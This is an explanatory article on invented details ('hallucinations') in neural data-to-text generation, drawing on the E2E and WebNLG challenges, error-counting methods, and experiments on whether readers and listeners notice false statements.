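# Invented Details in Neural Data-to-Text Generation

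## What does a data-to-text system do, and what counts as an invented detail?

A data-to-text system turns structured data into prose, such as a match report from a table of scores, a short biography from an infobox, or a restaurant description from a database entry. Early systems filled in handwritten templates. From the mid-2010s, researchers turned to neural networks, which learn the task from pairs of data and human-written text. These networks produce fluent, varied sentences, but they sometimes include details that are not in the data.

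A compact example comes from the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition in "end-to-end natural language generation" for which 17 institutions submitted 62 systems. Each system had to turn a handful of facts about a restaurant into a recommendation. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, analysed the entries and printed several outputs for this input:

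name[Cotto], eatType[coffee shop], near[The Bakers]

TR2, a system that fills in templates, produced "Cotto is a coffee shop located near The Bakers", which states each input fact once and adds nothing. Three neural systems made errors. TGen, the organisers' own baseline, invented a price range in "Cotto is a coffee shop with a low price range", then added a correct sentence about the location. Gong left out the type of venue in "Cotto is a place near The Bakers", and Sheff2 got it wrong in "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers". All three outputs read well, and the crowd worker who compared them gave each a score above 80, against 100 for TR2's sentence.

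The three outputs contain three different errors:

- An addition, or invented detail, is a statement that the input does not support. The input has no price, so "a low price range" is an addition.
- An omission is an input fact that the output should state and does not. "A place" leaves out the coffee shop.
- A wrong value is a statement that contradicts the input, such as "pub" where the data have a coffee shop.

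Dušek and colleagues count "pub" as a single value error, since the sentence does give a type of venue, though one could count it as two errors, a missing coffee shop and an added pub. They also count repetitions, where a text mentions the same value twice.

Errors often occur together. In *E2E NLG Challenge*, Puzikov and Gurevych (2018) report the output of a neural model they built but did not enter in the competition. The model described The Golden Palace, a riverside coffee shop with English food, high prices and an average customer rating, as "a high priced coffee shop located in the city centre". This gets the location wrong and omits the food and the customer rating. One of the competition entries described The Cricketers, which is listed as not family-friendly, as "a family-friendly restaurant that is not family-friendly".

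Reiter discussed the three Cotto outputs on a blog about language generation. In texts that carry medical, financial or engineering information, Reiter considers additions and wrong values completely unacceptable, and the omission of important facts very undesirable.

### Inputs, reference texts and datasets

The bracketed line about Cotto is a meaning representation, the structured input for one text. Each attribute and its value form a slot. The E2E inputs use eight attributes: name, type of venue, food, price range, customer rating, area, a nearby landmark, and whether the place suits families. Each input has three to eight of them, in no fixed order.

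Other datasets store facts as triples of subject, predicate and object. The Cotto input would become two triples, "Cotto | eatType | coffee shop" and "Cotto | near | The Bakers". Triples can describe more than one thing, because the object of one triple can be the subject of another. For example, a third triple could give the price range of The Bakers. Systems can therefore make errors that are hardly possible with a flat list of slots, such as attaching a fact to the wrong subject or reversing a relation.

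A reference text is a human-written text paired with an input. The network learns to reproduce reference texts during training, and researchers compare new outputs against them during evaluation. The E2E organisers collected about eight different reference texts for each input from crowd workers, paying two US cents for each text, which they expected to take 20 seconds to write. For a fifth of the dataset, the workers saw a picture with icons on a map instead of a written list of attributes, because a pilot study had shown that pictures led to more natural phrasing.

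Five datasets account for most of the research:

- E2E has 51,426 restaurant texts for 6,039 different meaning representations.
- WebNLG pairs small sets of triples from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, with texts that crowd workers wrote to express them.
- WikiBio pairs the infobox of a Wikipedia biography with the opening sentence of the article. Nobody wrote the sentence from the infobox, so the two often differ in content.
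- RotoWire pairs the statistics of professional basketball games with journalists' summaries. These run to several hundred words and use only some of the numbers.
- ToTTo pairs a Wikipedia table, with a few cells highlighted, with a one-sentence description. Its annotators edited existing sentences until the table supported them, and *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) lists it among the clean datasets that took significant manual effort.

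What counts as an omission varies between datasets. A RotoWire summary that stated every number in the table would be unreadable, so a generator has to choose which ones to include. The standard is less clear in E2E, where workers could skip a value they thought unimportant (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2017, *The E2E Dataset*), but the evaluation of the competing systems treated every missing slot as a fault.

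### Templates and neural generators

Puzikov and Gurevych entered the challenge with a template system they built in a few hours. They noticed that most of the human descriptions mention the attributes in a similar order, and wrote one pattern to match. It begins "[name] is a [familyFriendly] [eatType] which serves [food] food" and goes on to the price range, the customer rating, the area and the landmark. They then cut the pattern into pieces, one for each attribute, and added rules that include a piece only if the input has that attribute. A few more rules improve the wording, for example by writing "a customer rating of 3 out of 5" instead of "a 3 out of 5 customer rating", and a last step corrects articles and punctuation.

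For Cotto, such a system has only the name, the type of venue and the landmark. It cannot add a low price range, because no rule would apply. This guarantee holds only if the templates are accurate, though. Some entrants extracted their templates automatically from the human descriptions, and Dušek and colleagues suspect that one of these systems, FORGe3, inherited errors from those descriptions.

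A sequence-to-sequence model has no such pieces. An encoder turns the input into lists of numbers, and a decoder produces the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the words so far. If x is the input and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

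P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network so that the reference texts become more probable, but nothing in the formula ties a phrase to a slot. After "Cotto is a coffee shop", the decoder assigns probabilities to a full stop, "near", "with" and every other option. If it selects "with", the words that most often follow in restaurant descriptions are about prices and ratings, and the absence of a price from x is only one influence on what comes next. TGen also ranks several candidate texts by how well they match the input, yet its output still included the low price range.

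The name and the landmark are right in all three faulty outputs, probably because all three systems use delexicalisation. They work with placeholders for the name and the landmark and put the real values in afterwards. The errors are in the venue type and the price range, which the network has to put into words itself.

A large language model that receives the facts in a prompt follows the same formula, with the instruction as part of x. Diffusion language models, a recent alternative, fill in many positions of a text over repeated passes instead of working from left to right. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) compares them with left-to-right models on ToTTo.

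### The word "hallucination"

Most of the literature calls invented details hallucinations, but studies define the term differently. The most common scheme comes from work on summarisation, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies it across the field. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. An extrinsic hallucination is one that the source can neither confirm nor refute. In one of the survey's examples, the data describe the Pickwick Hotel as moderately priced. Placing the hotel in a high price range is an intrinsic hallucination, and placing it in San Diego is an extrinsic one. In a basketball example, the table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses. A record of "18-4" is intrinsic, while the claim that Houston has won six of its last seven games is extrinsic because it can't be worked out from the statistics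 of a single game.

Dušek and colleagues use the word only for added information, while Reiter uses it more broadly, for content that is untrue or at least absent from the input. The first two vocabularies correspond as follows.

| Error | Output for Cotto | Ji and colleagues | Dušek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | "a low price range" | extrinsic hallucination | added information (hallucination) |
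| Omission | "a place" | no category | missed slot |
| Wrong value | "a pub" | intrinsic hallucination | value error |

So two studies can report different hallucination rates for the same outputs without either being wrong. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination and found that definitions varied greatly. Most evaluations compared the output with the source input. Seven papers used outside knowledge instead, 11 left it unclear what the judges compared the output with, and five gave no definition at all.

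Recent papers define hallucination differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes "a confident incorrect response", a definition that only 35% of the recent papers it examined share. This definition suits question answering, where a model can decline to answer, better than restaurant descriptions, where the expected output is always a plain statement. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) asks authors to specify three things before they use the word: the world that serves as the standard, the part of it that the model is given, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. In data-to-text generation, usually the input is the standard, the model is given all of it, and the input takes precedence over anything the model learned in training.

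### Faithfulness and truth

An output can therefore be true and still count as an error. Ji and colleagues call agreement with the source "faithfulness" and agreement with real-world facts "factuality", and a text can have either without the other. If Cotto really is cheap, TGen's sentence is true, but the price range is still an invention because the system had no grounds for it. If instead the database is out of date and Cotto has become a pub, the Sheff2 output happens to be true, and TR2's sentence is false even though it is faithful to the source.

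Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, separated the two properties by experiment. They took true triples about Czech and Slovak subjects and swapped some of the names, places and dates for others of the same type, so the inputs were well formed but false. One such input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. The instructions told the language models to use only the triples and to keep every value exactly, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout still produced 1620, the historical date. By the standard of faithfulness, 1620 is an error because the input gave 2013.

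There are good reasons to score faithfulness to the input rather than truth. An evaluator can check faithfulness using only the input and the output, whereas checking truth may require research into every restaurant or patient. In E2E there is often no truth to find. For example, a place called Loch Fyne serves French food in one input and Japanese food in another. Separating faithfulness from truth also shows where a repair is needed. If a record is wrong, someone has to correct the database, and a generator that silently replaces values with more plausible ones makes the error harder to discover. It would also replace values that were unusual but correct.

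Ji and colleagues point out that extrinsic material can come from accurate background knowledge and make a text more informative. They allow more of it in open-ended dialogue systems, because those also have to keep a user engaged, but very little in data-to-text generation. Faithfulness doesn't correct errors in the data, so a faithful summary of a medical record that contains the wrong dose is still dangerous.

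### Paraphrase, inference or invention?

The Cotto errors are easy to classify because the wording stays close to the data, but people write more freely. In a sample of 50 E2E pairs, roughly 40% of the human texts added or left out something. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024) counts such divergence in a reference text as a form of hallucination too. Some of these divergences are plain mistakes, while others raise the question of how far a writer may go beyond the literal values.

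Puzikov and Gurevych quote a reference text for The Eagle, a coffee shop whose data include food[French]. The crowd worker never mentioned France and instead described a dining experience "featuring a variety of wines and cheeses". Similarly, in the example Novikova and colleagues use to introduce the dataset, one worker has Loch Fyne "providing wine and cheese at a low cost", while two others, given the same input, simply call it French. The icons may have influenced the workers' wording.

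The data should support a paraphrase, and a reader should be able to recover the data from it. "Wines and cheeses" fails both tests, because a French coffee shop may well serve no wine, and a place with wine and cheese may be Italian. The inference is plausible, since many people associate wine and cheese with French food, but it is about French restaurants in general, and the text presents it as a fact about The Eagle. On a strict reading, the sentence contains an addition (the wines and cheeses) and an omission (the French food).

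Vázquez and Torres (2026), in *Impact of Enriched Meaning Representations for Language Generation in Dialogue Tasks*, reproduce a second, more extreme example, a crowd worker's reference text for The Cambridge Blue, a cheap pub with English food. The worker wrote that it serves "delicious Tuscan Beef for the cheap price of £10.50". "Cheap" is in the data, but £10.50 is only one of many prices that would fit it. "Delicious" is a judgement, and the input has no customer rating to support it. The beef dish is invented, and it also conflicts with the English food because Tuscany is in Italy. An annotator could therefore defend labelling it either "addition" or "wrong value", though it is hard to read the dish and its price as anything but inventions.

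In the most frequent and mildest case, many workers wrote "restaurant" when the input gave no venue type, as in "a low-rating riverside French restaurant". Every place in the dataset serves food, so the word is a fair default in everyday English. In the dataset, however, "restaurant" is one possible venue type, alongside "pub" and "coffee shop". A writer who uses the word loosely has technically added a venue type that the input didn't give, and the text would be wrong if the place were a pub.

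Smaller changes of meaning also occur. Several workers rendered familyFriendly[no] as "adults-only", which Puzikov and Gurevych mark as questionable because of its connotation. The phrase also adds information, since a place may be a poor choice for children without turning them away. Another text in Vázquez and Torres's examples turns a price range of "more than £30" into "Prices start at £30", which most readers would accept as a paraphrase. Another worker changed "riverside" to "city centre". A real building could be in both places, but E2E treats them as alternative values of one attribute, so Puzikov and Gurevych class the change as modified content.

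How to judge these cases depends on the purpose of the text. One workable test is whether the data would justify what a reader might do because of the detail. Someone who wants a rough idea of where to eat loses little if "restaurant" turns out to mean a pub with a kitchen. Wine and cheese might be harmless in a chatty recommendation, but a real fault in a listing for a coffee shop that has no licence to sell alcohol. The £10.50 is a fault in almost any setting, because a customer could turn up expecting to pay it. Reiter makes the same point about Cotto, that a person who went there for the low prices and found it expensive would not be happy. Even the mild cases become serious in a medical or financial report, because readers act on its exact wording.

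Evaluators cannot leave the question open in this way, because they have to label every phrase. Some keep a middle category, as in FaithBench, a collection of machine-written summaries whose annotators could mark a passage as unwanted, benign or questionable. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined that collection with data-to-text outputs and other material to test hallucination detectors. It had to reduce those labels to two, hallucinated or not, and reports that unclear boundaries and noisy labels still hamper this kind of evaluation.

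Others write a rule, as the annotation guide in *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) does. It excuses "reasonable inference", which it defines, for consistency, as information that is absent from the input triples but present in the reference text. Annotators can apply this rule with little disagreement, and it would allow "restaurant" and the wine and cheese wherever a human writer had used them. But it makes the crowd worker who wrote the reference the judge of what is reasonable, so it would also excuse a generator that offered Tuscan beef for £10.50 at The Cambridge Blue.

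## How often did the first neural generators add, drop or change facts?

The E2E NLG Challenge gave researchers their first chance to count such errors across many generators at once. The challenge, which closed on 31 October 2017, received 62 submissions, about a third of them from industry (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2018, *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge*). Teams whose systems scored in the lower half could withdraw their results, and two industry groups did. Fourteen teams then each chose one or two primary systems, 20 in all, which the organisers evaluated in detail alongside their own baseline, TGen. The published error rates may therefore be slightly lower than the rates across all submissions.

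Twelve of the 20 primary systems were sequence-to-sequence models. Three more learned from data in other ways, two followed handwritten rules, and three filled in templates. The rule-based and template systems are a useful comparison for the neural ones.

None of the 630 test inputs appeared in the training data, even with the restaurant names removed. The test inputs were also longer, averaging 6.9 attributes compared with 5.5 in training. But they used the same eight attributes, so they contained new combinations of facts but no new kinds of fact.

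### Two counts of the same systems

Dušek and colleagues estimated the errors in two ways. Crowd workers compared outputs with their inputs and marked missing and added information. Separately, a script searched the outputs for phrases that express each attribute and value, and compared the matches with the input. Both methods sort outputs into four groups: correct, addition only, omission only, and both. The table gives the percentage of each system's outputs in each of the last three groups.

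| System | Method | Crowd workers: added / missed / both | Script: added / missed / both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUDA | handwritten templates | 19 / 7 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| DANGNT | handwritten rules | 9 / 17 / 0 | 0 / 12 / 0 |
| FORGe3 | templates from training texts | 10 / 29 / 1 | 0 / 55 / 3 |
| Slug | neural, checks its candidates | 8 / 17 / 1 | 1 / 4 / 4 |
| Gong | neural, checks its candidates | 6 / 19 / 1 | 4 / 2 / 2 |
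| TGen | neural, checks its candidates | 7 / 23 / 1 | 3 / 16 / 2 |
| Harv | neural, checks its candidates | 9 / 35 / 4 | 2 / 30 / 14 |
| TR1 | neural, no check | 8 / 42 / 0 | 0 / 52 / 0 |
| Sheff2 | neural, no check | 9 / 62 / 3 | 0 / 88 / 6 |

Across all 21 systems, the crowd workers marked additions alone in 6 to 19% of outputs, and the script found them in 0 to 6%. When texts with both faults are included, the ranges are 7 to 19% for the crowd workers and 0 to 16% for the script, whose highest figure was for Harv.

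Omissions were generally more common than additions by either method. The median system had omissions alone in 25% of its outputs according to the crowd and 23% according to the script. The two methods differed more on additions alone, with medians of 9% and 1%. However, the crowd marked more additions than omissions for TUDA, and the script did the same for Gong.

The evidence is thin for Dušek and colleagues' observation that systems that added less tended to omit more. In the crowd's figures, the pattern depends on TUDA, which had the most additions and the fewest omissions. Among the other 20 systems, additions stay near 9% whether a system omitted something in 14% of its outputs or in 62%. In the script's figures, the systems with no addition-only outputs include both the most complete (TUDA) and the least complete (Sheff2). How the outputs were sorted also contributes to the pattern,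 because a system that omits something from 88% of its texts has few left in which an addition could be the only fault.

### Why the two counts disagree

The crowd workers marked additions in 19% of the outputs from TUDA, Puzikov and Gurevych's template system, while the script found no errors in any of them.

Puzikov and Gurevych had checked 100 of their template system's outputs for development-set inputs and found no errors. On the same inputs, they counted 9 cases of dropped content and 4 of modified content for TGen, and 49 cases of dropped content and 4 of modified content for their own neural model. They call this analysis subjective. They were also judging templates they had written, and their list of error types did not include additions. Even so, a system that only fills gaps in fixed sentences seems unlikely to add made-up details to one in five texts.

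A likelier explanation is noise in the crowd's answers, which nobody checked. TUDA also wrote the longest texts, averaging 31 tokens against 24 for the human references, which gave workers more wording to object to. The results for the two systems with handwritten rules, DANGNT and FORGe1, also suggest noise. The script found no additions in their outputs, but the crowd marked additions alone in 9% of them. Some of those marks may be defensible, because a rule can also supply a default word such as "restaurant". But 9% is also the median for all the systems, so the crowd's figures give no evidence that the neural systems invented more than these two did.

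The script, by contrast, can miss additions, because it recognises only eight attributes and the phrases that the organisers listed for them, a list they extended after looking at 500 examples from the development set. It would count a low price range that is not in the input as an addition, but not a selection of wines, a dish or a word like "delicious". Its figures for additions are therefore probably too low for any system that generated text freely.

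The script can overcount omissions because it treats a correct but unfamiliar phrase as a missing fact. This probably explains part of the result for FORGe3, which took its templates from the varied human texts. The script found omissions alone in 55% of FORGe3's outputs, compared with 29% for the crowd. Conversely, Dušek and colleagues attribute TUDA's perfect score partly to its repetitive wording, which the script's patterns probably covered well.

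Puzikov and Gurevych counted four cases of modified content in 100 inputs for each of the two neural models, which suggests that changed facts were rarer than dropped ones. This is the closest figure for wrong values, because neither method has a separate group for them.

### Systems with and without control over content

A plain sequence-to-sequence model has no mechanism to ensure it expresses each slot once, so most teams added one. Eight of the 13 sequence-to-sequence systems, including TGen, generated several candidate texts and penalised those that did not seem to match the input. Two others, Chen and Zhang, changed the attention mechanism, which weights the input tokens at each step, to track what the text had already covered. The other three, Adapt, TR1 and Sheff2, had no explicit control.

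Each of the eight sequence-to-sequence systems that checked their candidates did better than all five that did not, whether judged by the crowd or by the script. The crowd judged 53 to 74% of the eight systems' outputs fully correct, against 26 to 51% for the other five. Measured by the script, the ranges were 54 to 92% and 5 to 50%. The same five systems also came last when crowd workers ranked overall quality. Puzikov and Gurevych's neural model, which also lacked such a check, dropped content about five times as often as TGen.

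Dušek and colleagues caution that the comparison is not controlled, since the systems differed in more than one respect. Almost all of the gap is in omissions. If texts that also had omissions are included, the crowd marked additions in 7 to 13% of the outputs of the eight systems with a check, and in 8 to 16% for the five without. The script's range was higher with a check, at 2 to 16%, than without, at 0 to 13%. One reason may be that some of the systems without a check wrote very short texts, which leave less room for additions. Chen and Sheff2 averaged 16 and 17 tokens. The challenge is good evidence that checking candidates reduces omissions, but not that it reduces additions.

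Other kinds of control also worked. Sheff1, a non-neural system, chose the next slot to express and then the words for it, and 93% of its outputs were correct according to the script. Templates did not guarantee correct outputs, since only 60% of FORGe3's were correct according to the crowd and 41% according to the script.

Slug and Slug-Alt come closer to a controlled comparison, because they came from the same team and shared a design. Slug-Alt trained only on the more complex sentences in the data, to make its style more varied. The script found additions, with or without an omission, in 5% of Slug's outputs and 13% of Slug-Alt's. The crowd's figures were 9% and 13%. Slug-Alt also produced the sentence that describes a restaurant as both family-friendly and not family-friendly. The more varied style seems to have made the output somewhat less accurate, though Slug-Alt still did better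 than most systems that aimed for variety.

### The WebNLG challenges and unfamiliar subjects

Unlike E2E, the first WebNLG challenge, also held in 2017, tested systems on categories that were absent from the training data. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) reports that about half of the test set covered categories from the training data, such as airports and astronauts, and the rest covered five new ones, including artists and politicians. The half with new categories used 159 properties (the middle part of a triple), 108 of which had never occurred in training.

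Some neural systems did much worse on new categories than on familiar ones. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference texts, the neural entry from Ireland's ADAPT Centre came first on the familiar categories with 60.6 but fell to 10.5 on the new ones. UPF-FORGe, a grammar-based system, fell only from 40.9 to 35.7. BLEU does not distinguish invented facts from unusual phrasing, but the human judges also favoured UPF-FORGe. According to Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues (2020), in *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task*, its human scores were high on every criterion and stable across familiar and new categories. Its design only partly explains this, because its developers had also written templates by hand for the new properties. The 2017 judges gave a single score for semantic adequacy, so their ratings do not separate additions from omissions.

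The 2020 challenge did separate them. For 178 English inputs, three judges rated each text on sliders from 0 to 100. Among other qualities, they rated data coverage (whether the text described everything in the data), relevance (whether it described only what was in the data) and correctness (whether it gave the right subject and object for each fact). Castro Ferreira and colleagues also screened their workers, which the E2E organisers did not do when they counted errors. They identified 21 unreliable annotators, who had supplied about a quarter of the English judgements, and replaced or discarded their work. If the E2E workers were similarly unreliable, the strange result for TUDA is less surprising.

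By 2020 most teams were using pretrained models such as T5 and BART, which are networks trained on large amounts of general text before any training on the task. The table shows the average relevance scores of some systems and of the human reference texts. "New names" means a familiar category with entities that were not in the training data.

| System | Method | Familiar data | New names | New categories |
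|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | crowd workers and students | 94.1 | 97.1 | 93.4 |
| RALI | handwritten templates | 93.0 | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| Amazon AI | T5 with a planner | 93.6 | 96.3 | 95.7 |
| FBConvAI | BART | 93.1 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| Huawei | neural, with placeholders for names | 92.2 | 85.6 | 80.8 |
| UPC-POE | neural, extra Wikipedia data | 90.5 | 83.0 | 76.4 |
| NILC | BART | 96.3 | 88.2 | 73.6 |
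| ORANGE-NLG | BART, extra Wikipedia data | 93.7 | 79.0 | 71.7 |

On familiar data, nearly all the systems scored about as well as the human texts. The best neural systems kept their scores on new categories, but NILC's relevance score fell from the highest of all to one of the lowest, and its correctness score fell even further, from 93.1 to 65.9. Pretraining alone does not explain the difference, since FBConvAI and NILC both used BART.

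By these scores, the best systems of 2020 were hard to tell from human writers, but a good result on familiar subjects did not guarantee one on new subjects. The scores are not error rates. A relevance score of 95 does not mean that 5% of the texts contained an invention, because a judge could take off a few points for any reason, and even the human texts averaged about 94.

In *Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation*, Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2021) counted omissions directly by searching the outputs of 25 WebNLG systems for each input entity, such as a person, place or date. The 2017 systems omitted at least one entity in 10 to 77% of their texts, depending on the system. For the 2020 systems, the range was 3 to 51%, with a median of 10%. These figures include some false alarms because the search can miss entities that the text does mention. In a test on human-written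 texts, it found only about three quarters of the mentions that annotators had marked, or about four fifths when near matches counted.

A text can also mention every entity and still be wrong. Huawei's system left out an entity in only 4% of its texts, less often than almost any other system, but it had one of the lowest relevance scores. Faille and colleagues print several outputs that use an entity from the input in the wrong role. One places the Acharya Institute of Technology in Mumbai. In the data, the institute is in Bangalore, and Mumbai is the location of the council that gave it its technical status. Another moves a monument from Adams County, Pennsylvania, to Cumberland County, which appears in the data only as Adams County's northern neighbour.

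### What the rates depend on

Much depends on the length of the text. By the script's estimate, Slug, Gong and Sheff1 made fewer than 1.5 errors for every 100 slots, but 7 to 9% of their texts contained an error. If each fact in a text goes wrong independently with probability p, the chance that a text with n facts contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each fact has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, a restaurant description with seven facts has a 10% chance of containing at least one error, and a report with 50 facts has a 53% chance. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that errors are independent, which real errors are not. Still, an error rate per text means little without the length of the texts.

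The range of possible values also matters. Six of the eight E2E attributes have fewer than seven values each, and most of the systems handled the other two, the name and the landmark, with placeholders or by copying. A generator trained on such data has few things to invent, mainly prices, ratings, cuisines and types of venue. WebNLG has a much wider range of properties and names. In one of Faille and colleagues' examples, a system received five triples about Lady Anne Monson, who was born in England and lived in India, and wrote that "the country is the birth place of Joh Davutoglu", a name that does not appear in the input.

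The balance between additions and omissions depends on whether the system has to choose which facts to include. E2E and WebNLG texts are supposed to include every fact in the input, so each omission counts as an error, but a number missing from a basketball summary usually does not. Studies of these longer summaries mostly found unsupported and false statements. The finding that omissions outnumber additions in E2E therefore applies to short texts that are meant to be complete.

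## Why do listeners and readers fail to notice an invented detail?

People who use these systems usually cannot compare each text with its input, as the people who counted these errors could. The E2E inputs follow a format common in spoken dialogue systems, where someone asks a voice assistant for a place to eat and hears a sentence or two in reply. From TGen, the listener would hear that Cotto is "a coffee shop with a low price range" and that it is near The Bakers. All three claims come in the same tone of voice, and the listener cannot know that the database supports the venue type and the location but not the price.

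When a system invents the detail that Cotto, a coffee shop, is cheap, the usual signs of a mistake are missing. The reply is grammatical, low prices are plausible for a coffee shop, and price matters to someone choosing where to go. This is partly because the decoder tends to produce phrases that are common in restaurant descriptions, which are also the phrases a listener expects. An omission can be easier to notice. "Cotto is a place near The Bakers" sounds vague, so the listener may ask what kind of place it is, whereas a listener who hears that Cotto is cheap has no reason to ask about the price.

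### Ratings with and without the input

The E2E organisers had crowd workers rank five outputs from different systems for the same restaurant, by either naturalness or quality. The workers who judged naturalness saw only the texts and were asked, "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" Those who judged quality also saw the input meaning representation, and their question covered grammar, fluency, adequacy "and other important factors".

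Dušek and colleagues split the rankings into pairwise comparisons of systems, 42,390 for naturalness and 29,790 for quality, and calculated an overall order from them. They repeated the calculation 200 times with random samples of the comparisons. The table shows the places that five of the 21 systems held in at least 95% of these runs, and the share of their texts that stated the input correctly and completely.

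| System | Method | Naturalness (input hidden) | Quality (input shown) | Fully correct: crowd / script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheff2 | neural, no check | 1 | 20–21 | 26% / 5% |
| Slug | neural, checks its candidates | 2–3 | 1 | 74% / 91% |
| Chen | neural, tracks coverage | 2–4 | 20–21 | 27% / 11% |
| TUDA | handwritten templates | 5–10 | 2–4 | 74% / 100% |
| TR2 | templates from training texts | 20–21 | 15–16 | 73% / 66% |

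Sheff2 came first for naturalness but shared last place for quality with Chen, which also did well on naturalness. Raters who saw only the texts preferred Sheff2 to template systems that were right far more often, although only about a quarter of its descriptions were fully right, or one in twenty by the script's count. Slug did well on both measures, so natural wording is not itself a sign of error, but it is very weak evidence of accuracy.

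Length may explain part of the result. Sheff2 and Chen produced the shortest texts, and a short, plain sentence has few places where the wording can go wrong. Raters also seem to have preferred conventional phrasing, since the systems designed for the most variety mostly ranked low on naturalness.

The result is weaker evidence about invented details than it may seem, because most of Sheff2's faults were omissions and its rate of additions was not unusual for the challenge. The naturalness raters were not asked whether the texts were accurate, so they did not fail at their task. The rankings therefore show that raters who cannot see the input miss unfaithfulness in general, whether facts are missing or added.

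Showing the input doesn't guarantee that a rater will penalise an invention. One worker had the Cotto data in view and scored five outputs as follows:

| Output | Fault | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Cotto is a coffee shop located near The Bakers." | none | 100 |
| "Cotto is a coffee shop and is located near The Bakers" | no full stop | 97 |
| "Cotto is a coffee shop with a low price range", then a sentence with the correct location | invented price range | 85 |
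| "Cotto is a place near The Bakers." | missing venue type | 85 |
| "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers." | wrong venue type | 82 |

The worker gave the invented price the same score as the missing venue type. The wrong venue type scored only three points lower, though it would send someone looking for coffee to a pub.

These are one person's scores for one input, and the scale had no fixed end points, so 85 does not mean "85% right". It's unclear whether the worker overlooked the price or noticed it and considered it a small fault in a good sentence. Another worker was much harsher about a similar error, giving 20 to "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One". That output calls a coffee shop a pub, but it also leaves out the customer rating. The same worker gave only 50 to an accurate description with an awkward opening, "A coffee shop near All Bar One is Clowns."

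In a third set, the worker ranked Slug-Alt's "family-friendly restaurant that is not family-friendly" second out of five, ahead of complete and consistent descriptions from FORGe1 and TUDA. Dušek and colleagues attribute those two systems' lower scores to less fluent wording. They also cite earlier research in which users cared more about correct content than about fluency. A single question about overall quality may not reveal that preference, because a rater can credit a fluent sentence for its style and deduct only a little for its content.

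### Experiments on written and spoken answers

Psychologists and search researchers have tested more directly whether people notice false statements. Their experiments used answers to general questions, not texts generated from a data record, so they are only indirect evidence of whether people notice invented details in restaurant descriptions.

In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) wrote four versions of an answer to each of ten questions. Two versions were correct, one with a source and one without. The other two contained planted errors, one with a source that did not support the answer and one with no source. For a question about combining mountain hikes with Malbec wine, the correct answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina. The false one recommended the Penedès region of Catalonia, which does not produce Malbec, and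 its source was a real web page about wine tours there.

Each of 96 crowd workers saw one version of every answer and rated its factual correctness, their confidence in it and their satisfaction with it. The researchers designed the errors to be isolated and easy to detect, but concluded that the workers could not recognise them. The workers were not significantly less confident in false answers, or in answers with a bad source or no source. Workers who said they knew a topic well were not significantly better at telling the versions apart.

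The conclusion is slightly too strong. The results table lists a p-value of 0.014 for the effect of the errors on rated correctness, which is below the researchers' threshold of 0.05, although the effect was too small for them to give it a size. The effect also varied from question to question, so people may have caught some of the errors. The first round, with 36 workers, had too little statistical power to detect a modest effect, so the researchers recruited more.

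The result was clearer in a companion study, where 27 workers noticed when answers covered only one side of an issue or went into detail on only one. Such an imbalance is at least partly visible in the answer itself, but to spot a false claim about Catalan vineyards, a reader has to know something that is not in the answer.

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on spoken answers. Across two preregistered experiments, 1,222 people judged the credibility of short answers on subjects such as appendicitis and the Titanic. Some heard the answers from a voice assistant, others watched a chatbot type them out, and the rest read them as an encyclopedia entry. The information was the same in all three formats. Half the answers each person received contained errors.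 In the first experiment, each faulty answer had two to four errors. Some were factual, and others were contradictions, such as the advice to make loud noises near a wolf so that it does not notice you.

Overall, people rated the accurate answers as more credible than the faulty ones, but in both experiments the gap was smaller for the voice assistant than for the encyclopedia text. In the first experiment, people were better at telling accurate from faulty answers when they watched the chatbot than when they listened to the voice assistant. In the second, they did no better with the chatbot than with the voice assistant, and worse than with the encyclopedia text. In both experiments, format had a small effect on how well people told the answers apart.

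Anderl and colleagues suggest two reasons. A listener usually hears an answer only once, whereas a reader can go back over it. A conversational format may also lead people to assume, as they normally do in human conversation, that the other party is trying to be truthful. The participants' ratings give some support to the second explanation. Participants felt more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being when they heard or watched an assistant, and those who felt this more strongly also tended to find the information more credible. However, this is a correlation, and the participants only watched or listened to recordings.

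Ease of understanding doesn't explain why participants found speech more credible than text. People who found the information easier to follow also found it more credible, but on average participants rated speech as harder to follow. Distrust of the technology didn't protect them much either. Participants said they trusted online encyclopedias most in general, but they still found the same information more credible when it came from an assistant.

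Speech does not always make false statements harder to detect. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, people who judged whether others were lying were about as accurate with audio or video as with written transcripts. They recognised true statements more often than lies. Checking a machine's answer is a different task, though, since a human speaker's manner might offer clues.

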